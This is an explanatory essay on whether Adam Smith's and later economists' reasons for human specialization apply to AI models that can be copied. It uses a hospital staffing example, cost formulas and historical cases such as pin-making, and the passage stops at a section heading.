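# Why human workers specialize, and whether the reasons apply to AI that can be copied

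## What is being asked, and what is a copyable AI worker?

Specialization means that a worker keeps to a narrow range of tasks. Division of labor is broader and means that several workers split up a job, whether or not they differ in skill. Both are common in human economies, and economists since Adam Smith have offered reasons why. Most of those reasons start from a limit on what one person can learn, attend to or be trusted with. AI systems lack some of these limits and have others of their own, so it isn't obvious which reasons apply to them.

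A hospital employs different people as its surgeon, radiologist (a doctor who reads scans) and accountant because each job takes years of training and nobody has time to train for all three. If the hospital wants a second radiologist, it can't copy the first, so another person has to go through the training separately.

Now suppose a developer has trained one AI model that has the knowledge of all three professions, leaving aside the surgeon's manual skill. The hospital can run three copies of it. One advises in the operating theatre, one reads scans and one does the accounts, so the labor is divided much as before. But because every copy has all three sets of knowledge, the accounting copy can read scans without retraining on a day with many scans and few bills. The question is whether a hospital staffed this way still has any reason to want specialists, and if so, what kind.

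### Training, running and copying

A current AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network makes fewer mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The computing power used to train and run a model is usually called "compute".

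Running a trained model is separate from training it and is called inference. Someone loads the weights onto a set of chips and gives the model something to work on. Each running instance is a copy. A copy's context is the material it has available while it works, including instructions, documents, stored notes and the results of tools such as a web search. The context window is the limit on the total length of this material. Two copies of the hospital model, one given a scan and the other a ledger, have identical weights and differ only in their contexts.

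A copy's weights normally stay fixed while it works. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) points out that this is unlike a human career, since a system may change profoundly during development and then not change at all in use. A person learns on the job whether or not anyone plans it. If someone clears the accounting copy's context at the end of the day, the copy loses what it learned about the hospital's billing habits, unless someone saved it as notes or used it for further training.

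Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen body of material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. This changes the weights and so produces a new model, but the hospital can run as many copies of the new model as of the old one.

Copying therefore duplicates everything that training put into the weights, including skills that nobody has written down. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh imagines a company that runs a million equivalents of its best engineers, with their judgment and tacit knowledge intact. He contrasts this with people, who spend years and sometimes decades teaching one another their jobs because brains can't be copied. He gives the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms would work, but the claim about copying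 is much more likely to be right than the rest because it follows from what weights are.

### What a copy costs

Copies are cheap but they aren't free. The clearest statement of the difference is in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI: developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while one running instance needs a few dozen. Write $F$ for the cost of developing the model, $r$ for the cost of running one copy for an hour, and $H$ for the hours that all the copies work between them. Then

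$$\text{total cost} = F + rH, \qquad \text{cost per hour} = \frac{F}{H} + r.$$

Each additional copy adds $r$ for each hour it works and nothing to $F$, whereas each additional human worker must be trained at a separate cost.

Two sources give rough figures for $r$. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, costs $1 to $10 to run on a software task that takes a person an hour, compared with $50 to $100 in pay for an engineer. The cost was higher in a case from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company set nine Claude agents (copies with tools and a goal to pursue) to work in parallel on one AI safety research problem, running experiments and sharing findings on a common forum. They worked 800 hours in total and used about $18,000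 of compute, or about $22 an hour. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Anthropic sells the model and chose and reported this single task, so the cost is more informative here than the score.

According to the same Epoch AI estimate, OpenAI has enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", counting only tasks that the models can already do. The 90% interval is wide, from 400,000 to around 300 million, but $F/H$, the development cost per hour of work, is small throughout that range. Suppose a model cost $500 million to develop and its copies worked eight hours a day for a year. Development would add less than three cents to each hour of work with 7 million workers, and about 43 cents with 400,000.

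The sum understates the compute used in development, because a training run follows a long series of experiments that also use compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and training and running models for users. Development therefore takes a large share of the company's compute, but that amount doesn't grow when the hospital starts up a fourth copy.

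This also changes how much training is worth paying for. Nobody would spend $500 million on educating one radiologist, but a developer can spend it on a model, since every copy benefits. Epoch AI turns the point into a small formula. Let $T$ be the compute spent on training and $I$ the compute spent on running copies. Twice as many copies do twice as much work, so output rises in proportion to $I$. Better training also lets each copy do more with the same running compute, and if that effect follows a power law, output is proportional to $I \cdot T^{c}$. Double both kinds of compute and output goes up by a factor of $2^{1+c}$, which is four if $c$ is 1. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests a value around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, and the trade between training and running holds only over a few orders of magnitude. For the hospital it means that adding accountancy to a model that already reads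 scans is an expense the developer meets once. (Whether the extra knowledge makes every copy dearer to run is a different matter, and it will come up again.)

The compute available to run copies limits how many there can be. Developers now often get better answers by letting a model work longer on each request. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that each copy then needs more compute, so a developer may be able to serve fewer copies at the same time. Compute is therefore still scarce even when workers can be copied, and someone has to decide how to use it.

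### Three things that people call AI specialization

A "specialized AI" may mean any of three arrangements, and much disagreement comes from confusing them.

One is *narrow weights*, where a developer trains a model for a small range of tasks from the start or fine-tunes a general model towards them. Recommender systems, which pick the next video or product to show a user, are an everyday example. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* lists them, along with models for biology and robotics, among the likely uses of compute outside the leading language-model companies. A recommender can't do the hospital's accounts, whatever its instructions, because it lacks the ability.

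Another is a *specialized role on shared weights*, in which copies of one model do different work because they have different instructions, documents, tools or decision-making authority. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports, from Anthropic's own figures, that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Two of these agents might run on the same Claude model, one with instructions to fix a bug and the other with experimental results to analyze. They are specialists only in the sense that two equally trained clerks at different desks are, because exchanging their contexts would exchange their jobs.

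The last is a *restricted service*, a system that its operator permits to do only certain things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that one company builds on top of another company's general-purpose model. If an airline runs the chatbot, it will rebook a flight but decline to help with chemistry homework. The underlying model could do the homework well, but the airline's instructions and filters restrict what the chatbot does.

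A single system can be narrow in all three ways at once, but the reasons for each are different. Dwarkesh, though enthusiastic about copying, expects future firms to use highly specialized versions of their best AI workers, because complex skills seem to take up a lot of room in a model and storing all of them in every version would be wasteful. (He thinks plain facts take so little room that most versions would keep them.) If he is right, that is a reason for narrow weights. It doesn't apply to the airline, which wants its chatbot confined to flights because a chatbot that offers legal opinions is a liability. The airline would want this just as much however general the underlying model was. And if the hospital finds that a copy makes more mistakes when a patient's scans and the quarterly ledger are in the same context, it has a reason to split the work between two copies, but not yet a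 reason to buy two models.

Earlier statements of the question tend to cover only part of this. *Does generality pay*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3, compares the cost of developing and using a suite of narrow systems with that of one more general system at the same level of competence. That comparison is useful for deciding about weights, but it leaves the questions about roles and restrictions open. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* recommends that the field replace generality as its guiding aim with adaptability, meaning how many tasks a system can learn and how quickly. One general model that adapts fast to each new job could meet that standard, so the recommendation doesn't require many narrow models, although the title suggests it does.

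Users can't always tell from outside whether an AI product is one model or several. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that any general capability is in principle a composition of many specialized operations, and that software usually hides this composition from the customer. ChatGPT looks like a single system but, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, combines several models of different sizes with web access and other components. Conversely, a hundred assistants, each with its own name and task, may all run on the same weights.

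### Comprehensive AI services, and a test

This bears on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a well-known picture of where AI is heading that Drexler proposed while writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He described a growing collection of services that perform tasks such as translation, engineering design and planning, with some services coordinating others and some developing new ones. The collection becomes general as it covers more of what people want done, and no single system in it has to be a general agent. Much of the earlier writing had imagined advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals that is good at everything and improves itself. Drexler offered CAIS partly as a description of how AI was already developing and partly as a safer course to follow.

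People often use human economies to argue that advanced AI should also consist of many specialized providers that trade with one another. No single company makes everything, since it is usually cheaper to buy a service from a specialized firm than to build up the skill in-house. The strength of this analogy depends on why firms and people specialize. If they do so mainly because each person must learn each skill separately, an economy of AI copies could look quite different, and the hospital payroll example wouldn't tell us much about AI.

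Drexler's example of a translation service shows why the three senses matter. The service only translates text from one language to another, but he expects it to do this better if it has deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and chemistry. It is a restricted service running on very broad weights. Evidence that there will be many such services is therefore not by itself evidence that there will be many narrow models. Someone could accept most of CAIS and still expect a single general model to run nearly all of the services.

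So for each reason people specialize, we need to ask what constraint produces specialization in people and whether a copy faces that constraint. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* lists human limits to start from: skull size, lifespan, the reach of the senses, and people's inability to hand their abilities directly to one another.

Drexler seems right that limits of time, information and resources rule out universal competence for any system, however well it learns. But the hospital needs only three professions, and a developer who trains a model in all three has trained every copy. The limit on learning time therefore applies to each human worker separately, but only once to all copies of a model. Another limit on time does carry over to AI. A surgeon can't be in two operating theatres at once, and a single copy can't give all its compute to two patients. More copies can share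 the work, and they can all be generalists, so this limit leads to division of labor without specialization. Other constraints have little to do with skill. A hospital may keep its accountant away from the drug cabinet however much pharmacology the accountant knows, and copying the accountant doesn't weaken the reason for that separation.

The test starts with people, so it can show that a human reason for specializing doesn't apply to copies, but it can't rule out that copies have other reasons to specialize. One possible reason is that a large model costs more to run than a small one. This has no close human parallel, since a surgeon's salary doesn't rise because she also knows some French.

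## Do Adam Smith's three gains from dividing labor have counterparts in AI?

Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) gives the best-known list of reasons for dividing labor. Smith says that workers who repeat one operation become more dexterous, lose less time switching between tasks, and invent machines that make their operation easier. All three reasons concern how a job affects the person doing it, and a job affects a copy of an AI model differently.

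### The pin factory

*Of the Division of Labor*, Smith's first chapter (on Econlib), uses pin-making as its example. One man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, a fourth points it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Smith says he saw a small workshop where ten men, some doing two or three operations each, made about twelve pounds of pins a day. At a little over 4,000 pins to the pound, that is about 48,000 pins, or 4,800 per man. He says a man working alone and without training in the trade could not make twenty in a day, and perhaps not even one. On these figures, dividing the work multiplies output per person by at least 240.

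The weak part of Smith's comparison is the man working alone. Peaucelle (2012) points out in *Rhetoric and Logic in Smith’s Description of the Division of Labor* that this man is untrained as well as unspecialized, and beginners are slow at any trade. An AI copy that made whole pins would have been trained in all eighteen operations, so the useful comparison for AI is between a trained all-rounder and a trained team.

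That gap seems to be much smaller. Peaucelle and Guthrie (2011), in *How Adam Smith Found Inspiration in French Texts on Pin Making*, estimate it from the test that French pin-makers' guilds set for new masters, who had to make 1,000 pins alone. They guess that this took half a day, so an all-rounder could make 2,000 pins a day and a team would make 2.4 times as many per worker. The estimate is rough, since the half-day is a guess, the candidate used older tools, and people work carefully in an examination. But 2.4 is probably closer than 240 to what a trained worker gains from joining a team.

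Smith's picture of one man per operation is also too simple. His count of eighteen operations apparently comes from an article in Diderot's *Encyclopédie* whose author numbered the steps of the process, while the French sources describe only eight or nine trades. Peaucelle and Guthrie cite a 1746 contract hiring one man for a year to do everything from drawing the wire to whitening the pins. Specialists and all-rounders worked side by side, and the two historians conclude that the mix made no difference to productivity. Their evidence is partly that everyone used the same tools, which is weaker than a count of pins per person would be.

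They also report a failed attempt to divide the work further. Fixing the head onto the pin took more than half of the labor, so it was the obvious operation to split. Some workshops had a child slip the head onto the shaft and a woman strike it into place. But it was quicker for the woman to do both, because she could thread with her left hand while she struck with her right hand and foot. Splitting a job creates a handover, which adds work whether the workers are people or copies.

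### Practice and talent

Smith illustrates the gain in dexterity with nail-making. A blacksmith who has never made nails can make 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, and one who makes them now and then can manage 800 to 1,000. Boys under twenty who had never done any other work made more than 2,300. (Cannan's notes in Econlib show that Smith gave different figures in his earlier lectures, where the practiced boy made about six times as many nails as the novice, compared with about nine times in the book.) Peaucelle asks why the slower blacksmiths didn't hand the work over to the boys, and whether the boys had special tools. These are fair questions about the size of the effect, but they give little reason to doubt that practice helps.

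A better objection came from Dugald Stewart, a philosopher at Edinburgh who lectured on Smith's work. Stewart accepted that practice makes workers faster but thought they soon reach a limit at a task as simple as drawing wire. He couldn't believe that the wire-drawer would get any worse by changing places with the cutter for a day or two. Peaucelle adds a case from the silk trade of the 1830s, where weavers in Lyon, who did varied work, were roughly 70% more productive than the more specialized weavers of London on the same looms. The London weavers' wages had collapsed by then, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of specialization. Even without it, Stewart's argument shows that practice is a reason to keep people in one trade only if the skill takes long to learn or fades without use.

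For an AI model, practice happens mainly in training, and every copy gets the benefit. Since the weights then stay fixed, a copy that the hospital keeps on scans all year will read them no better than one started this morning, saved notes aside. Nor does the model's skill with scans fade while its copies do the accounts. So Smith's first gain is lost as a reason for copies to specialize. (The developer still has to pay for the practice, and the cost of learning a skill raises questions of its own.)

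In the second chapter, *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour* (Econlib), Smith argues that differences in talent are largely an effect of the division of labor, not its cause. In his example, a philosopher and a street porter were much alike until they were six or eight years old. Then they went into different occupations, and the difference grew until the philosopher was too vain to see any resemblance. Cannan comments that Smith partly ignores and partly denies the advantage of giving people work that suits their age, size or strength, and Smith probably did underrate inborn differences.

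Smith thought that people start out very nearly the same and specialize anyway, because their work changes them. So the fact that copies start out the same doesn't by itself show that they have no reason to specialize. But work doesn't change a copy the way it changes a person. If one copy worked as a porter for a year and another as a philosopher, clearing both contexts would make them identical again.

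Practice at a single trade also depends on demand. In his third chapter, *That the Division of Labour is Limited* (Econlib), Smith observes that nobody can live by one trade unless enough people want what it produces. A nailer who can make 1,000 nails a day, 300 days a year, couldn't sell even one day's output over the year in the remote Highlands of Scotland. A human specialist needs an income for the whole year, but an AI copy can run for one day and then stop, so thin local demand doesn't prevent people from getting expert work done. It does still limit specialized models, because a developer who fine-tunes a model for nail-making has to recover the cost from however many hours of nail-making people will pay for.

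### The cost of changing tasks

Smith's second gain is the time saved by not switching between tasks. A country weaver with a small farm has to walk from the loom to the field and back. Even when both jobs are under one roof, Smith says, a man "saunters a little" before starting the new one, and his mind isn't on it at first. He thought country workmen who changed tools every half hour became lazy from the habit.

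Smith offers no measurements. Peaucelle calls the weaver's lost time imaginary, since a real weaver chose his work by season and weather, weaving in winter and farming in summer. That seems right about the time spent walking between loom and field, but it doesn't address Smith's claim that workers saunter when they change tasks. AdamSmithWorks' *Division of Labor, Part 1* (2019), a commentary that accepts all three gains, treats the saving of time as a forerunner of time-and-motion studies, in which managers timed each movement of a job.

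Peaucelle cites Ford's trials of car assembly, using figures from a history of American manufacturing. In 1912 a car took 12.5 hours of labor. In 1913 Ford tried a team of six unspecialized workers who moved along the line, which cut this to 5.6 hours. With 140 specialized workers at fixed posts it fell to 3 hours, and with 177 on a longer line to 2.85. The best result, 1.55 hours in 1914, came from three parallel lines with 78 workers each. Peaucelle correctly concludes that the most divided arrangement wasn't the most productive, but the drop from 5.6 hours to 3 supports Smith. The trials don't show how much of that drop came from less walking and fetching and how much from practice.

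A change of task can cost a model two things. If the new task needs different weights, the operator has to load them onto the chips. The copy also has to read its new context, which means processing every token (a word or piece of a word) before it can answer. Let $W$ be the size of the weights in gigabytes, $B$ the gigabytes per second that the operator can load, $n$ the number of tokens in the new context and $v$ the tokens per second that the chips can read. The time lost is

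$$t = \frac{W}{B} + \frac{n}{v},$$

and if the task changes every $D$ seconds, the share of working time lost is $t/D$.

As a rough illustration, if a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes and load at 50 gigabytes per second, loading takes ten seconds. If the chips read a 20,000-token context at 5,000 tokens per second, reading takes another four. A model that switched tasks every half hour, like Smith's workman, would lose 14 seconds in 1,800, or less than 1%. The workman loses a sixth of his day if he saunters for five minutes in each half hour. The true values vary a lot with the hardware, but the total would have to be about twenty times larger for the model to lose as much. However, a copy may finish a job in one minute, and if it then needs new weights, the same 14 seconds equal almost a quarter of the time it spent on the job.

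The first term, $W/B$, arises only if the operator uses several models. A general model that reads scans and does accounts has no new weights to load when the work changes, and the same chips can even process both kinds of request together. Separate narrow models may be smaller and so load faster, and a developer can shorten loading further by storing each specialty as a small set of changes to a shared model. But a general model avoids changing weights at all, so the time lost in switching tasks, which is a reason for people to specialize, is here a reason to use one general model.

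The operator could avoid loading by keeping each narrow model permanently on its own chips, but the chips reserved for an accounting model would then stand idle whenever there were no bills. John Rae, a Scottish-born critic of Smith, described a similar problem in 1834. A man who owned the tools of several trades would leave at least three-quarters of them idle at any moment, so it was better for each man to keep to one trade and use its tools all day. In Rae's account, as Peaucelle reports it, people specialize to keep their equipment in use. With AI the expensive equipment is the chips, and a general model can keep them in use by processing scans when there are no bills.

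The second term, $n/v$, remains, but most of it applies to a specialist too. A copy that reads only scans still has to read each new patient's file. Sticking to scans saves it from rereading material common to all of them, such as the hospital's reporting rules, but an operator can often store that material in processed form and reuse it. A copy also doesn't saunter between jobs. If the operator starts it with a fresh context, nothing from the last job is left to distract it. (A context crowded with material from earlier jobs can cause mistakes, but that is a problem of attention rather than lost time.) Smith's second gain therefore provides only a modest reason to handle similar jobs together.

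### Who finds the improvements

Other economists have doubted Smith's third gain more than the first two. He claims that workers who attend to a single operation all day will notice easier ways to do it, and that ordinary workmen invented many of the machines in use. His example is a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine so that the valve worked by itself and he could go and play.

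Cannan's note in Econlib calls the story largely mythical. The story seems to have grown out of a 1744 account in which Humphry Potter, a boy who attended an engine, added a catch that raised its speed from at most ten strokes a minute to fifteen or sixteen. In 1718 Henry Beighton built an engine that replaced the tangle of catches and strings with something better. So even in the corrected version an attendant made an improvement, but an engine builder then improved on his work.

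Besides attendants, Smith credits the makers of machines and the "philosophers or men of speculation", whose trade is to observe everything and who can therefore combine ideas from distant fields. Peaucelle collects the arguments of Smith's critics. Lord Lauderdale thought that the gains came from the tools, not from dividing the work, and pointed out that Scottish distillers worked 22 times faster in 1799 than in 1785 without any division of labor. Rae believed that invention came first and the division of labor followed. Stewart accepted Smith's first two gains but not the third, because a machine that takes over an operation replaces the divided labor rather than making it more productive. Henry Brougham, a former student of Stewart's, replied to Lauderdale that tools and the division of labor are too closely connected to treat as rival causes.

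The history of pin-making supports Smith's critics more than it supports Smith. In 1824 the American engineer Lemuel Wright patented the first pin-making machine. A later version combined eight operations under the eye of one worker, so a specialist inventor had recombined the work that workshops had divided. In 1965 the economist Nathan Rosenberg offered a compromise, which Peaucelle quotes. He argued that when technology is simple, a narrow job helps a worker find small improvements. As technology becomes more complex, solutions draw on many fields, and a worker who knows only one operation knows too little to find them.

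Improvements spread more easily among AI copies than among human workers. Potter's catch would have spread anyway, since anyone could see it and build another, but a knack that a nailer can't put into words spreads slowly if at all. When one copy of an AI finds a better method, the operator can add it to the other copies' instructions, give them a new tool, or train them on records of the successful work. Training can pass on even a method that nobody has described.

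Part of Smith's third gain carries over to AI, because finding an improvement still takes close attention to one problem. If the hospital runs a thousand copies on scans and asks none of them why the images from one machine come out blurred, it may never learn the reason. Somebody has to give a copy that question and the compute to pursue it, while other copies carry on with the scans. Copies may even do worse than a workshop of people, since copies with the same weights and similar contexts may all overlook the same thing.

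Copies still have a reason to divide labor, but not to specialize in Smith's sense. His pin-maker gave one operation his full attention for life, so he knew little else. The philosopher had broad knowledge but did not work with the machine every day. One person rarely has time to gain both breadth and daily experience. A copy of a general model can spend a week on a single valve, drawing on physics, metallurgy and the repair records, and then go back to reading scans.

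## Does the cost of learning a skill still force specialization when skills can be copied?

Many skills take years to learn, which gives people a reason to specialize even if repetition never makes them faster. Learning to read scans takes a person just as long whether she goes on to read ten a day or ten a year. This reason is separate from the benefit of practice, and Dugald Stewart objected to Smith that practice matters little when a worker soon masters the job.

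*Specialization under Uncertainty* (Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh, 2004) summarizes Rosen's argument in *Specialization and Human Capital* (1983) that investment in a skill is a fixed cost, so using the skill more raises the return. If someone studies for $k$ hours and then uses the skill for $u$ hours, each worth $v$, every hour of study returns $vu/k$, so doubling the hours of use doubles the return.

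The time it takes to learn a skill gives people a reason to specialize even when they are equally talented. Suppose two equally able people are going to read a hospital's scans and keep its accounts, and each skill takes 2,000 hours to learn. If each learns both skills, they study for 8,000 hours in total, and each person uses each skill half the time. If each learns a different skill, they can do the same work after a total of 4,000 hours of study, and it doesn't matter who learns which.

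### Forty million hours or forty thousand

The saving grows with the number of skills. Take 1,000 workers and 20 skills, again at 2,000 hours a skill. If everyone learns everything, the total is

$$1{,}000 \times 20 \times 2{,}000 = 40 \text{ million hours},$$

or 40,000 hours each, which is about twenty years of full-time study. If each worker learns one skill, the total falls to 2 million hours, or a year each, and the group still has 50 people with every skill.

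Now suppose the workers are copies of one AI model. Someone has to create each skill once, which takes $20 \times 2{,}000 = 40{,}000$ hours, and every copy then has all twenty. This total is the same whether a copy goes on to use one skill or all of them, so specializing saves no time, whereas it saved the human workers 38 million hours.

The 40,000-hour total favors AI because it assumes that a model can learn a skill in as many hours as one person. But each skill could take 50 times as many hours to put into the model, 100,000 instead of 2,000, before the total reached the 2 million hours of the human specialists. With 10,000 workers, each skill could take 500 times as many.

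A human specialist can also get stuck in a declining trade. Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh, in a term paper for a course taught by the economist Gary Becker, model identical workers who must choose their skills before they know which of two industries will prosper. A worker can divide the training time between both trades, but usually ends up less skilled in each. (In one version of their formula, half the training time gives about 71% of the full skill.) Some workers always specialize completely, but if the industries' fortunes vary enough, others learn both trades so that they can move between them. An AI copy doesn't face this choice if training has given it both skills in full.

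### How far should a team divide the work?

Rosen's argument gives a reason to specialize but doesn't explain where specialization stops. Becker and Murphy do so in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first appeared in 1992). Like Smith, they assume that workers start out identical, and they ask how many of them should share a job.

They treat the tasks in a job as points on a line from 0 to 1, so that a team can divide the job as finely as it likes. Every task is necessary, as a pin without a head is no use to anyone. Total output $Y$ therefore equals the output of whichever task the team does least of:

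$$Y = \min_{0 \le s \le 1} Y(s).$$

The output of task $s$ is the time spent working on it, $T_w$, multiplied by the worker's productivity at it, $E$. Productivity depends on the time the worker has spent learning that task, $T_h$, and on general knowledge $H$, which makes each hour of learning more effective:

$$Y(s) = E\,T_w, \qquad E = d\,H^{\gamma}\,T_h^{\theta}.$$

Here $d$, $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are positive numbers. The important one here is $\theta$, which measures how strongly learning time raises productivity. If $\theta$ is 0.5, a worker who spends four times as long learning a task becomes twice as productive at it.

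A worker with $T$ hours for a task has to divide them between learning and working. Output is highest when the share that goes to learning is $\theta/(1+\theta)$, which is a third if $\theta$ is 0.5. Substituting that share into the formula gives

$$Y(s) = A\,H^{\gamma}\,T^{1+\theta}, \qquad A = \frac{d\,\theta^{\theta}}{(1+\theta)^{1+\theta}}.$$

The exponent on $T$ is greater than 1, so doubling the time spent on a task more than doubles its output. Part of the extra time goes into learning, which makes the hours spent working more productive.

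Now let $n$ workers form a team and take equal shares of the tasks. A person working alone spreads one unit of time over the whole line. A team member spreads it over $1/n$ of the line, so each task gets $n$ times as much time. Putting $n$ in place of $T$ gives the team's output, and dividing by $n$ gives output per member, which Becker and Murphy call $B$:

$$Y = A\,H^{\gamma}\,n^{1+\theta}, \qquad B = \frac{Y}{n} = A\,H^{\gamma}\,n^{\theta}.$$

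When $\theta$ is 0.5, each member of a team of 25 produces five times as much as someone who does the whole job alone. Both spend a third of their time learning, but the team member has only one twenty-fifth as many tasks to learn.

If nothing offset this gain, everyone in the market would join one enormous team, and only the size of the market would limit specialization, which was Smith's view. Becker and Murphy think that something else usually stops it first. In any large city many people have the same specialty and compete for the same customers, so the market could support narrower specialists than it does. They also ask why the pin factories of Smith's day didn't merge and divide the work further. (They concede that the factories may have made different qualities of pin or sold to separate local markets.)

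Their answer is coordination cost, written $C(n)$, which rises with the size of the team. Members shirk more when each gets a smaller share of the output. Anyone who controls a necessary task can hold the others up for more money. Misunderstandings multiply as well, and one of them can stop production. Net output per member is then

$$y = A\,H^{\gamma}\,n^{\theta} - C(n),$$

and the team should grow until one more member would add as much to the cost as to the benefit.

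Pediatricians are one of their examples. Most don't specialize in particular childhood diseases, though they would know more about a disease if they did. Parents often can't tell what is wrong with a child, so they would have to visit several narrow specialists before finding the right one. Doctors do specialize in childhood cancer and liver disease, where diagnosis and treatment require much more knowledge. Historians could likewise become more expert by each studying only a few years, but events continue from one year to the next, so they would constantly have to consult one another.

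A numerical case shows how the two forces balance. Set $A H^{\gamma}$ to 1, $\theta$ to 0.5 and $C(n)$ to $0.1n$, so that

$$y = n^{0.5} - 0.1n.$$

The gain from one more member, $0.5/n^{0.5}$, equals the 0.1 lost to added coordination when $n$ is 25. Each member of a team of 25 produces $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$, compared with $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ for a person working alone. In a team of 100, coordination would use up each member's entire output.

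### Taking out the learning time

A copy's productivity is already in its weights when it starts work. Call it $e$. The copy spends no time learning, so all its time goes into the work. If $n$ copies share a job, each task gets $n$ units of working time, the team produces $en$, and each copy produces $e$ however large the team is. Net output per copy becomes

$$y = e - C(n).$$

The benefit no longer depends on $n$, but the cost still rises with it. Becker and Murphy mention this possibility in a single sentence, without discussing AI, and say that one-member "teams" are then efficient.

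Suppose each copy is as skilled at every task as a member of the 25-person team is at a few. That person produces 5 before coordination costs while working two-thirds of the time, so the same skill used full time produces 7.5. A copy working alone nets $7.5 - 0.1 = 7.4$, while a copy in a team of 25 nets $7.5 - 2.5 = 5$. These figures leave out the cost of training and assume that coordinating copies costs as much as coordinating people, though the actual cost may be higher or lower.

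$n$ counts the workers who combine their efforts on one job, and an economy can have any number of teams, so a one-member team doesn't mean that a single copy will do everything. A thousand people would form 40 teams of 25, while a thousand copies would form a thousand teams of one, each doing whole jobs. In the hospital, one copy would read a patient's scan, write the report and prepare the bill while another did the same for the next patient.

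Epoch AI's formula for the returns to copying also assumes that output per copy doesn't depend on how many copies there are. Neither argument is based on measurements of real teams of copies, and both leave out deadlines. If a job takes one copy 25 hours and a patient needs the result within an hour, it may be worth the extra work of coordinating 25 copies, any of which could do any part.

Lower coordination costs lead people to specialize more, but without the gain from learning, they don't give copies a reason to split up a job. In the example for people, halving the cost to $0.05n$ raises the best team size from 25 to 100. Becker and Murphy point to traditional families, which could divide work extensively because relatives who care about one another are less inclined to shirk. Copies of one model might cooperate at least as well as relatives do, but that would only make splitting a job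 less wasteful. If coordination costs were zero, copies would produce the same amount whether they divided jobs or each did whole ones.

Some skills cost less to learn than others, so we can compare how much people specialize in each case, although nobody can test the effect of removing learning costs from human workers. In law and economics, an economist can work with a lawyer, or one person can train in both fields. Training in both fields is more common there than in health economics, and Becker and Murphy attribute this to the much greater cost of a medical degree. This is only one comparison, and the two fields differ in other ways, but it is consistent with the argument about copies because people combine two specialties more often when the second costs less to learn.

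### Why more knowledge makes people narrower

General knowledge, the $H$ in the formula, makes learning more productive, so it raises the gain from having each worker learn fewer tasks. If more knowledge doubled the benefit in the example from $n^{0.5}$ to $2n^{0.5}$, the best team would grow from 25 members to 100. For copies, more knowledge would raise $e$, but the best team size would still be one.

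Becker and Murphy use this to explain why work has become much more specialized as countries have grown richer. In the nineteenth century, probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists, counting general practitioners and pediatricians as non-specialists. By the time Becker and Murphy wrote, over 75% of physicians in the United States were specialists. Engineering also divided. British civil engineers founded their institute in 1818, followed by separate societies for mechanical engineers in 1847, electrical engineers in 1871 and automobile engineers in 1906.

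These histories fit the theory but don't isolate the effect of knowledge, because markets were growing and communication was getting cheaper over the same period. Becker and Murphy also note that American physicians are much more specialized than those in Canada and Western Europe. Doctors in all these places can get much the same knowledge from medical journals, so something besides knowledge must affect how much they specialize.

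*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) gives better evidence. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, starts by observing that people can't hand over their education the way they can sell a machine. Each generation is born knowing almost nothing and absorbs knowledge at a limited rate. As the body of knowledge grows, future inventors have to study longer or settle for knowing a smaller part of it, in which case they need partners. For instance, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the design of the first microprocessor but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

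Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years a decade. He measured specialization by how often inventors who worked alone changed technical field from one patent to the next, and this rate fell by about 6% a decade.

Jones's sample of about 56,000 inventors wasn't random, because he got their ages by matching names and zip codes against a public website. His specialization figure covers only solo inventors who applied for their next patent within three years. And team size might have risen simply because working together became easier, which Becker and Murphy's theory would also predict.

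For each patent, Jones counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back, as a rough measure of how much knowledge it built on. Patents that built on more knowledge had larger teams, and their solo inventors were less likely to change fields. Because he compared patents from the same years, general improvements in communication can't explain these differences between fields. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41.

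Surprisingly, in 31 of 36 technical categories, inventors made their first invention at about 29, so people in the deeper fields weren't studying for longer. Jones explains this by competition between careers. If one field required far more education for the same income, people would avoid it, so the amount of study evens out across fields. Let $D$ be the depth of knowledge in a field and $b$ the share of it that one person learns. The time an education takes then depends on $b \times D$. If everyone is willing to study for the same time, an inventor in a field twice as deep learns half as large a share of it.

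That trade-off doesn't carry over to copies. A growing body of knowledge makes the model more expensive to train, but it doesn't force each copy to know a smaller part of it. (A model may have a limited capacity of its own, as a person does, and that bears on whether to train one model or several.)

The success of human research teams may not be a good reason for AI developers to have copies work in teams. In *The Rise of Research Teams*, Jones reports that papers by teams of economists have a large and growing advantage in impact over papers by single authors. One benefit of teamwork he describes is that it combines knowledge held separately by people with narrow expertise, but copies of a general model already share that knowledge. He also describes a drawback, which is that teamwork obscures who deserves credit and can therefore damage a researcher's career. Copies have no careers, although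 their operator may still want to know which copy made a mistake.

### Three conditions

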